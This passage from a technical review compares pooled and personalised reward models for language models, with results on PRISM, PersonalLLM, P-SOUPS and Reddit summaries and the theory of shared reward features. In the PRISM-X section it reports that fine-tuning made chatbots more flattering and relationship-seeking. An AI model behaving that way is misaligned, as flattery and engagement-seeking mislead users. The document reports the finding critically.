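The first stage is harder because the unknown weights multiply the unknown features, which creates many local minima. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed much the same model, called PReF, and concentrated on this problem. They arrange the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They use singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best reconstruct the table, then start training from those patterns, with a penalty on large weights. When they removed either this initialization or the penalty, results varied more between training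 runs.

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the features uniquely. Replacing two features with their sum and difference, and adjusting each person's weights to compensate, leaves every score unchanged. Predictions are therefore unaffected, but a learned feature may not match any criterion a person would name.

### Thirteen criteria and 500 simulated newcomers

Barreto and colleagues tested their model against known preferences by simulating people who judge chatbot responses by 13 measurable criteria. These ranged from simple ones, such as length or the share of letters that are vowels, to harder ones, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person likes or dislikes each criterion with equal strength, so 8,192 different people are possible. Each person always picks the response with the higher total score. The learner's training data contained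 the choices but not the criteria.

How similar people are depends on $p$, the chance that a person likes any given criterion. On average, two people share an attitude to half the criteria at $p = 0.5$ and to 88% at $p = 0.94$. In the standard setting, 60 raters with $p = 0.7$ labelled pairs from a training set of about 61,000, and Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, learned 32 features from their choices. The researchers then tested the model on 500 new simulated people.

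| Answers from each newcomer | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| None (pooled model) | 62.6% |

The personal model was about 8 points ahead of the pooled one with ten answers, but behind it with five or fewer. It was behind because the second stage doesn't use what can be learned about people in general from the raters' weights. Shrinking a newcomer's weights towards the raters' average, as in the previous section, would probably remove most of this disadvantage.

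As people became more divided, the pooled model became less accurate, while the personal model's accuracy hardly changed as long as it had at least 32 features. More raters also made the features more useful to newcomers, in line with Barreto and colleagues' bound.

Two features of the simulation favor the personal model. The 60 simulated raters never contradict themselves, and each supplied about 3,200 labels during training. Paid annotators sometimes label that many pairs, but ordinary chatbot users won't.

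Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a newcomer's answers as examples in the prompt. Both models predicted the newcomer's other choices no better than chance. This is weak evidence about what current models could do with a real person's answers, because both models date from 2024 and few real users care about the share of vowels.

### Why the features need rater identities

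An option that requires less training is to fit personal weights to the internal features of an existing pooled reward model. When Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten answers per newcomer, accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as the pooled model's 62.6%.

A pooled model may never learn to measure a feature that people value in opposite directions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A pooled model scores the two responses about equally, and measuring formality would not improve its predictions. If the data record who made each choice, formality predicts both users' choices, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

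However, some of the 8-point gap may come from the number of weights fitted for each newcomer. The pooled model had 1,024 internal features, so 1,024 weights had to be fitted from ten answers, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a pooled model's internal features can contain much of the information needed for personal predictions, and that rater identities help to extract it. The researchers kept the 4,096-number embeddings of a general-purpose reward model and used rater identities only to find a few combinations of those numbers. In their most diverse simulated population, this method predicted newcomers' choices 93.3% of the time from nine answers each, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model built on the same embeddings.

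### Reward models in place of people

Barreto and colleagues also ran a test with criteria they had not written themselves, using publicly available reward models as stand-ins for people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each reward model served in turn as the newcomer and labeled 50 comparisons, while the others served as raters. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and the version whose features came from pooled training.

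The choice of comparisons favoured personal models, because the researchers kept only those on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. With eight stand-ins, this leaves 5–3 and 4–4 splits, so a model that makes the same predictions for everyone can be right at most 62.5% of the time on average. With ten, the limit is 70%. The test therefore shows how well the methods handle contested comparisons, but gives little evidence of how much personal models would help on a normal mix of comparisons.

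Each reward model that stood in for a person was also a pooled learner, trained on many people's answers. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because averaging has probably removed some of the differences between those people. But individuals also answer inconsistently, which would make their weights harder to estimate, so the advantage could be smaller.

### Variations on the same idea

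*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes preferences by distance instead of by weights on features. In one version of the method, each person has an ideal point on a learned map of responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. The ideal point must be a mixture of a few prototypes that everyone shares, so only the mixing proportions are personal. The table compares this with the other methods.

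| Method | Shared by everyone | Personal | Answers from a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Features computed by a language model | Weights of any sign | 10–30 |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Base reward functions | Weights of any sign, with a penalty on large ones | 10–20, chosen for that person |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | A few combinations of fixed embeddings | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | About 4 to 50, depending on the dataset |
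| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | A map of responses and the prototypes | Mixing proportions | 10–20 |
| Shared representation (Park and colleagues) | A function that computes features | Weights of limited size | No fixed number; the bound depends on $d/n$ |

PReF needs fewer answers because it chooses its questions. After each answer, it looks for the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain, given the weights that are still plausible. If a person's first answers show how much they value brevity, the next question can compare responses that differ in some other way. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

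Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. After 15 answers each, the volunteers preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57–77%). This result suggests that some of what the features captured applies to real people, even though the features came from simulated users. But the study didn't include responses tuned to a pooled model of the same data, so part of the preference could reflect changes that nearly everyone liked.

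The number of answers a method needs depends heavily on how complicated the newcomers' tastes are. PAL was tested on a dataset of summaries where the labels depended only on length. A majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones, so one clear answer would be enough to place a newcomer in the right group. PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on this dataset from ten answers, compared with 55.4% for a pooled method.

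Each paper presents its own method as the strongest overall, but PAL did much worse when other teams tested it. Bose and colleagues tested methods on newcomers in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, using about four answers from each person. They measured 59% for PAL, 61% for a pooled model and 71% for LoRe. Barreto and colleagues measured only 55% for a version of Park and colleagues' method on the simulated newcomers. That version retrained part of the shared network on ten answers from each newcomer, whereas Park and colleagues' own procedure for newcomers freezes the shared part. Kang (2026) notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that other researchers have often found pooled models to match or outperform personalised ones.

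### When the raters' weights reveal the features

Whether training can find the right features depends on how the raters' weights differ. In the earlier example, episodes A and B have true features (3, 1) and (1, 2). If every rater gives both features a weight of 1, their choices depend only on the sums, 4 and 3. The wrong features (1, 3) and (2, 1) have the same sums, so they fit the raters' answers equally well, no matter how many answers there are.

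A newcomer who cares only about garbage should favour A by 2 points, but with the wrong features, the same weights favour B by 1 point. Different weights might fit this one pair, but if the errors vary from episode to episode, no single set of weights will fit every episode.

Adding some raters who care only about garbage solves the problem. Their choices reveal the first feature, the other raters' choices reveal the sum of the two, and subtracting gives the second. In general, the raters' weights must span all $d$ directions, or equivalently, the average of $w_j w_j^\top$ over raters must be invertible. Its determinant is 0 when everyone has weights (1, 1), and 0.25 when half have (1, 1) and half have (1, 0). Park and colleagues' guarantee for newcomers assumes a stronger condition, that the weights are spread fairly evenly over all directions.

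Kang's weaker condition, published in May 2026, requires the weights to cover only those directions in which an error in the features could change somebody's best response. Kang considers a system that keeps learning from a fixed group of users. After every choice, it refits the model and then samples responses, favouring those with high scores. Such a learner is called greedy because it never deliberately tries unpromising responses to gain information.

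Regret is the total score users lose because the system's top-ranked response isn't their best one. Kang proves that if the diversity condition holds, the greedy learner's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the condition fails, then for any learner in a broad class, there are preferences for which regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each tenfold increase in rounds adds at least a fixed amount to the guaranteed minimum.

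In a simulation with ten users and ten features, where the condition held, regret levelled off as predicted. In one of three runs, the system made its last mistake in round 102,781, after each user had answered about 10,000 questions, and ran for another 297,000 rounds without one. A bounded total can therefore still include many mistakes. Kang didn't simulate a population in which the condition fails.

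Kang's other assumptions appear to rule out that second case. They require each user's best response to beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin and limit the possible models to a closed and bounded set. As a result, features that produce a wrong recommendation must noticeably change some user's scores, and that user's choices will eventually reveal the error. In the two-feature example, the raters with weights (1, 1) get the right recommendation from either set of features, because only the sum matters to them. Kang's theorem for previously collected data also gives a strong guarantee under these assumptions without requiring diverse weights. Diverse weights therefore seem to matter mainly for new users, as in Park and colleagues' analysis, whereas Kang's theorems cover a fixed set of users.

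### How disagreement can help

When people have opposite preferences about a feature, their answers cancel in a pooled fit. A learner with personal weights can use the same answers to infer that the feature matters and how it varies between options. Disagreement helps identify shared features only when it comes from stable differences in weights, because random answers contain no information about the features.

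Disagreement can make newcomers harder to predict. When Bose and colleagues changed their simulated population from nearly uniform to very diverse, accuracy for newcomers fell from 93.1% to 86.4% with the pooled model. It fell less with LoRe, the personal model, from 96.1% to 93.3%.

Barreto and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect on the features by keeping the newcomers at $p = 0.65$ and varying only the raters. Both models did worse when the raters and newcomers came from different populations. As the raters became more evenly divided, the pooled model's loss grew, while the reward-feature model's did not. At the opposite extreme, $p = 1$, all raters would have identical weights and the features would be as ambiguous as in the two-episode example.

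### Where the approach breaks

Frozen features don't work for someone who judges by a criterion that no training rater used. Suppose a newcomer judges the blue agent by whether it leaves apples for the others, which no rater considered. If none of the features measures this, no set of weights can reproduce the newcomer's preferences. Like pooling bias, this error remains however many answers the newcomer gives, and an individual learner with its own features would eventually do better.

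Rare criteria are easy to miss with a small group of raters. If 5% of people use a criterion, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes none of them is 36% with 20 raters and 0.6% with 100. This problem couldn't arise in the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, because the newcomers used the same 13 criteria as the raters.

PAL and LoRe also restrict how a person's weights can combine the shared components. If PAL's prototypes represent ideal summaries of 50 and 200 words, the closest it can get for someone who wants 20 words is the 50-word ideal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes.

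Having too few raters causes trouble even when they use all the right criteria. The weights of $m$ raters span at most $m$ directions, so five raters cannot identify six independent features from their choices alone. For a simplified version of PAL with $K$ prototypes and embeddings of length $D$, Chen and colleagues prove that a newcomer's excess error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}},$$

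where $n$ is the number of answers from each person, including the newcomer. The first term comes from the shared part and falls only with more raters. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $K = 2$, it drops below 1 only when there are more than a million raters, and the loss itself can never exceed 1. The bound is therefore no guide to how many raters a real system needs, but it does show that a newcomer's answers cannot make up for a poor shared model.

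Too many features can undo the sharing. If there are at least as many features as raters, training can give each rater a private feature that equals their own score. The model then becomes a set of individual learners, with no guarantee that their features suit anyone else. Barreto and colleagues warn of this and recommend limiting the number of features or penalising complexity.

More features also mean more weights to estimate for each newcomer. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base functions when each newcomer gave 40 answers. A designer can choose the number of features by leaving some raters out of the first stage, estimating their weights from some of their answers, and checking how well the model predicts the rest. If the predictions for a person stay inaccurate as they answer more questions, they may be using a criterion that the features don't capture.

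## Pooled and personal reward models on language-model data

Comparisons of pooled and personal reward models on chatbot data have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues found that a separate model for each user was a strong baseline, which only a jointly trained personal model clearly beat. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that a pooled model beat every personal method on one dataset and lost by up to 13 points on another. The results are hard to compare partly because many of the "users" in such tests are reward models, language models playing a persona, or fixed rules rather than people, and the designer of the test largely decides how much they disagree.

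### Three datasets with different amounts of disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, mostly using LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023. Only the dataset of Reddit summaries has human raters, the five workers who had labelled the most comparisons. The second dataset, P-SOUPS, has six simulated personas with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The third uses eight reward models in place of human users.

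| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any dissent | With at least 30% dissenting | Users' match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

In PersonalLLM, at least one of the eight users disagrees with the majority on most comparisons, but on 71% of them only one or two do. One user matches the majority only 33% of the time and must account for much of this disagreement.

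In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) built that dataset from 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models so that quality alone wouldn't settle the choice. They simulate further users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. Among these users, one answer won a majority of the votes on only about half the prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward model descriptions of different people, one answer won a majority on close to 90%. The apparent need for personal models can therefore depend heavily on how users are simulated. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim that their simulated users faithfully represent human behaviour.

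### How the learners improved with more data

The table shows accuracy at three training-set sizes. The largest was 100,000 comparisons for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for the summaries and 50,000 for P-SOUPS. The joint model uses partial pooling, with one network trained on everyone's answers and a learned vector for each user.

| Dataset | Learner | 1,000 | 10,000 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | Pooled | 50% | 50% | 49% |
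| | Individual | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| | Joint | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | Pooled | 68% | 73% | 74% |
| | Individual | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| | Joint | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries (human) | Pooled | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| | Individual | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| | Joint | 57% | 66% | 68% |

It isn't entirely clear whether these sizes are per user or in total. Even if they are totals, 1,000 comparisons would mean 125 to 200 from each user, which is more than most chatbot users would ever give. The curves therefore start with enough data per user to favour individual models.

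P-SOUPS is an extreme case of pooling bias. Fifty times as much data didn't improve the pooled model, and couldn't have improved it much, because even the majority label matches these users only 51–59% of the time. The joint model's weak result on the smallest training set is more surprising, since partial pooling should help most when data are scarce. But this method doesn't estimate how much to pool. Unlike the individual models, it has to learn from the data what each user's vector means, and it evidently hadn't learned this from the smallest training set.

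Dong and colleagues describe all the methods as comparable on the human data, except for one that puts three retrieved examples in the prompt, which stayed near chance. They attribute the similarity to the workers' high agreement. The joint model still scored 6 points above the individual ones, as large a lead as on P-SOUPS, but without error ranges it is hard to know how much of that lead is real. A general-purpose reward model that had never seen these workers' answers scored 65%, better than the pooled and individual models.

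The pooled model probably reached only 64% here because the models had trouble telling which summary people in general would prefer. Separate models for five like-minded workers don't solve that problem. Disagreement among the workers can't explain the result, since a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match them more than 80% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

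Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability when a reward model adapts to individuals, but pooling caused a larger loss in their results. Their initial reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning in a standard test. Fine-tuning it separately for each P-SOUPS user lowered these scores to 82% and 77%, while fine-tuning it on the pooled data lowered them to 70% and 58%. Conflicting labels seem to have damaged the model's existing abilities, so the loss from personalization is not a reason to pool data, at least in this simulated case.

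### A minority user who is a reward model

User 8 in PersonalLLM, who matches the majority 33% of the time, shows how an average can hide a failure. The middle column averages the accuracies Dong and colleagues report for the other seven users.

| Method | Other seven users | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77% | 35% |
| Individual | 82% | 71% |
| Joint | 88% | 57% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 71% | 81% |

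The pooled model is much worse than a coin toss for user 8. Reversing all its predictions would give 65% accuracy, close to the 71% from user 8's own model, so this user's taste is largely the opposite of the majority's. The joint model has the best average accuracy, so a designer who looked only at averages would choose it, even though it is 14 points less accurate for user 8 than an individual model.

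GPO trains a small extra network on data from many users to predict a person's choices from a few of their earlier ones. It did best for user 8 but scored below 50% for two other users. Its average over all eight users is about 72%, almost the same as the pooled model's, but the two models fail on different users.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to prevent this kind of neglect during training. Their model gives each user weights on shared reward functions, and training puts more emphasis on users whose choices the model predicts badly. They report that it is more robust across users than earlier methods. Unlike user 8, though, a human rater may be hard to predict because they are careless, and emphasizing their answers would mostly mean fitting noise.

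Dong and colleagues also simulated the arrival of new PersonalLLM users who had given 30, 100 or 300 answers. GPO reached 83% with 30 answers and 85% with 100, the latter equal to individual models trained on the full dataset. The pooled model scored 74%. Using the most similar existing user's model gave 73–75%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the newcomer's answers gave 71–73%, slightly worse than not fine-tuning it. The comparison has no individual models trained on just those 30 to 300 answers, so it can't show how many answers an individual model needs to beat the pooled one. With the help of other users' data, 30 answers can be enough to nearly match individual models trained on the full dataset, at least when the newcomer never contradicts themselves.

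### A pooled win on PRISM, a personal win on summaries

Rezk and colleagues tested the methods on people whose answers were not used in the shared training. One test used the PRISM chatbot ratings, and another used a version of the Reddit summaries. PAL, PReF and LoRe all combine shared components with a few weights for each person. The per-user networks are closer to individual learners, though they are built on a shared language model.

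| | PRISM, one test pair per new user | PRISM, all test pairs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training users | 1,232, with 22 comparisons each | same | 10, with 2,097 each |
| New users | 139, with 14.5 each | same | 31, with 100 each |
| Pooled | 77.9% | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| Pooled, averaging over tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% | 38.7% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 82.6% |
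| Per-user networks | 52.8% | 49.7% | 76.8% |

On PRISM, the paper's main text reports 77.9% accuracy for pooling and 74.3% for the best personal method. These scores use only one test pair from each of the 139 new users, because a later evaluation step was expensive. With so few pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a sampling error of almost 4 points. The scores also varied between training runs, by 3.6 points for the pooled model and 2.2 for PReF, so the ranges overlap.

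The appendix gives scores on all the test pairs, which are a better guide. Pooling still comes first, but by less than 2 points. Every method did worse on the full set, so the single pairs were probably easier than average. Pooling's lower score on the full set is also closer to results elsewhere. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a pooled Bradley-Terry model scored 63.3% on a filtered version of PRISM with an 8-billion-parameter language model, and 63.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

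How the pooled model scored responses mattered more than the choice between pooled and personal models. The standard version computes a response's score from its last token (the last word or word fragment), while the variant averages scores over all the tokens. On PRISM the variant did worse than several personal methods, and on the summaries it fell well below chance. Someone who had tested only the variant would have concluded that personal models do better on both datasets.

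### Whether the number of answers explains the reversal

The two datasets provide similar amounts of training data in total, about 27,000 comparisons for PRISM and 21,000 for the summaries, but a training user gave about 95 times as many answers in the summaries as in PRISM, and a new user about seven times as many. The crossover formula predicts such a reversal from this difference in data per person.

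The per-user networks fit this account best. They were at chance on PRISM, where a new user had 14.5 comparisons for training and testing combined, and 3 points above the pooled model on the summaries. *EXACT* (2026) reports similar results for users with little data. Individual reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons each, scored between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying language model.

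But the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the results to sample counts alone. Rezk and colleagues used a reward model with 135 million parameters for the summaries and one with 500 million for PRISM. The summaries had ten training users, while PRISM had more than a thousand. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, which may help a pooled model. If people who ask about grief mostly want warmth and people who ask about code mostly want brevity, the prompt already provides much of the information that a personal weight would add.

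The largest difference may be in the preferences. Rezk and colleagues describe those in the summarisation data as "binary" and "stylistic", and they gave PAL, PReF and LoRe only two personal dimensions there. This sounds like the version of the data labelled only by length, on which PAL's developers had tested PAL. If so, the users' preferences are simulated, and new users are easy to classify.

Other scores on the summaries support this. Individual models trained on human labels scored 54–61% in *EXACT* with 20 to 100 comparisons per person, and those of Dong and colleagues reached only 62% with their largest training set. A far smaller language model seems unlikely to reach 77% from 100 human answers, let alone 87%.

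This would also explain why the two papers differ on how much personal models gain from the summaries. Dong and colleagues found a gain of 4 points over pooling, from 64% to 68%, while Rezk and colleagues found a gain of 13. Dong and colleagues used data from five prolific workers and tested a model with 7 billion parameters on further comparisons by the same five. Rezk and colleagues trained on ten users and tested on 31 others, which should have made the task harder. Their larger gain makes sense if the users in their data followed two opposite rules, but it is hard to explain if both papers measured the tastes of the same largely like-minded workforce.

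A cleaner test would keep one set of human raters and delete answers until each person had 100, then 50, then 15. If the ranking of the learners changed, the number of answers would have to be the cause.

Rezk and colleagues also cast doubt on two earlier results for personal methods. PReF's developers had tested it on data they called PRISM, but GPT-4o-mini had supplied the preferences by simulating exactly 50 users for each comparison. LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its results on PRISM, because of a problem in how it prepares the data. LoRe's developers had reported 71%, but Rezk and colleagues measured 57–60% for its two variants. This wasn't an exact replication, because they used a smaller language model and left out the ready-made reward model that one variant normally builds on. Still, the 71% is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

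### From ranking responses to writing them

A reward model that ranks existing responses well may still be a poor guide to writing new ones. Training a separate language model for each user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues considered a cheaper method called reward-guided decoding. The language model proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(\text{token}) + \lambda\, r_j(\text{token}),$$

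where $\pi$ is the language model's probability, $r_j$ is the reward for person $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. They then checked whether this combined score, added up over a whole response, still favoured the response that the person had preferred.

Reward models that ranked pairs accurately by themselves often did worse as part of the combined score. On the summaries, the per-user networks' accuracy fell from 77% to 50–55%, which is worse than the language model did with no reward (62–65%). LoRe kept its accuracy, at 81%. On PRISM, the pooled model lost its lead in guided use. Variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a hidden vector for each person from their answers, scored about the same as pooling there, despite ranking 10 points worse on the same test pairs.

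Across methods, the two kinds of accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With only eight methods to rank, tau typically differs from zero by about 0.29 by chance, so these values are consistent with either a weak relationship or none. They are too low for ranking accuracy to be a reliable stand-in for the other kind.

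Rezk and colleagues also had the systems write titles for researchers' abstracts, and scored each title by how many words it shared with the one the researcher had chosen. A 7-billion-parameter language model scored 45.5 with no personal data and 46.0 with guidance from either the pooled model or LoRe, although the pooled model had ranked 85% of title pairs correctly and LoRe only 66%. The score rose to 47.4 when the prompt included eight of the researcher's earlier preferences chosen at random, and to 48.9 when it included the eight most relevant ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, such examples made the titles worse.

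Like Blair and colleagues' dialogue system, a prompt with one person's examples is an individual learner that draws on the language model's prior knowledge. Titles are a favourable case for it, because examples of someone's titles show directly what their titles look like. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted choices only at chance when Dong and colleagues put three retrieved examples in its prompt. Titles are also a poor test of pooling bias. The rejected title in each pair came from a different, similar paper, so anyone could often pick the right one by reading the abstract.

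### Returning to the people behind the ratings

The most direct human test so far comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries came back to try models trained on their own earlier ratings. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 side by side, without knowing which was which, in four rounds on different topics:

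- the standard model
- a version with a prompt describing the participant
- a version fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings
- a version fine-tuned with a learned vector for each participant, built from components that all participants share

Participants preferred both fine-tuned versions to the standard model and the prompted one. The personal version's advantage over the pooled one was marginal. So other people's ratings clearly helped, but tracking who gave each rating added little.

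Several things could have kept that advantage small. PRISM has few ratings per person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also note that a pooled model can adapt to the prompt, as explained above. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, which suggests that much of what the models learned from the ratings was common to most people. (Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects.) The result might be different with hundreds of ratings from each person.

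The prompted version's weak performance doesn't contradict the title-writing result, because its prompts contained a participant's demographic details, sometimes with a summary of their preferences, rather than examples of their choices.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. Such a simulation can help in choosing a model for the average person, but it is poorly suited to measuring the gain from a personal model, because that gain depends on differences between people that the simulation understates.

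Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found the same flattening when judges decided which facts about a user should affect a response. Five language models agreed with one another more (average kappa 0.60) than three people did (0.43), and the models agreed with the people even less (0.30). A panel of language models would therefore understate how much people disagree and make pooling look safer than it is.

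The same three people compared personalised responses with generic ones, and in 54.6% of cases they judged the personalised response no better. Reward models trained on their combined ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. This is low, but the annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another. The annotators were also judging responses written for somebody else, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideally each response would be judged by the person it was written for. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits of a shared reward model than about what a personal one could do.

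### A benchmark with one question per user

*Personalized RewardBench* uses data that is partly human and partly simulated. Its 2,830 questions come from real users, and each has a list of things that an answer for that user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the list and one that avoids it, and human annotators checked both. The answer that follows the list is labeled "preferred", but the user did not choose it.

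One question per user is too few to fit an individual learner, so the personal methods had to work from a summary of the user's history. All of them were trained on other people's comparisons. The table averages accuracy over the benchmark's three topics.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, without the summary | 70% | 59% |
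| GPO, with the summary | 66% | 65% |
| VPL, with the summary | 56% | 67% |
| PAL, with the summary | 53% | 55% |

The plain Bradley-Terry model wins by 4 points with the smaller language model and loses by 7 with the larger one. A paper that tested only one of the two language models could have reported its result as a finding about personalisation. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 98–99% of the time when it received the user's actual list, so knowing the person helps a great deal here, but the methods can't work out enough of the list from the user's history.

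### Sharing policies instead of reward models

Sharing can also help when every user already has an accurate reward model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied simulated robots with scripted users who wanted them to move at different speeds and, in some tests, with a certain height or energy use. Each user had a separate reward model that was at least 90% accurate and fitted only to that user's comparisons, so there was no pooling at that stage.

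Training a robot from scratch for each user worked well for slow speeds and failed for fast ones. For one fast target speed, the robot's score stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with far more training than usual. The reward model could distinguish good movement from bad, but it gave too little guidance to a robot that had never moved fast.

Kim and Choi's method trains the robot for one user, saves the resulting policy, and checks how well every saved policy suits every user. Among the users for whom some saved policy is already reasonably good, it then picks the worst-served one and continues training from that policy. For example, a policy that has learned to trot for one user becomes the starting point for another who wants the robot to run. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model rates highest.

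With 100 users who differed only in preferred speed, average satisfaction rose from 0.35 with separate training to 0.51, and training time fell from 22 hours to 1.6 hours. The limit on training allowed at most 24 new policies, so many users shared a policy with others. The gain came mostly from moving in small steps to users with harder targets. When Kim and Choi let users choose among all the separately trained policies, satisfaction improved only slightly, and training in a random order did much worse for the hard targets.

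Diversity helps here because users with intermediate tastes provide the steps between an easy goal and a hard one, whereas in the reward-feature models it helps because opposing tastes reveal which features matter. A population with only extreme tastes would leave gaps between the goals. Kim and Choi leave language models and real users to future work. A pretrained chatbot can already write in many styles, so it may need intermediate steps less than a robot that starts from random movements.
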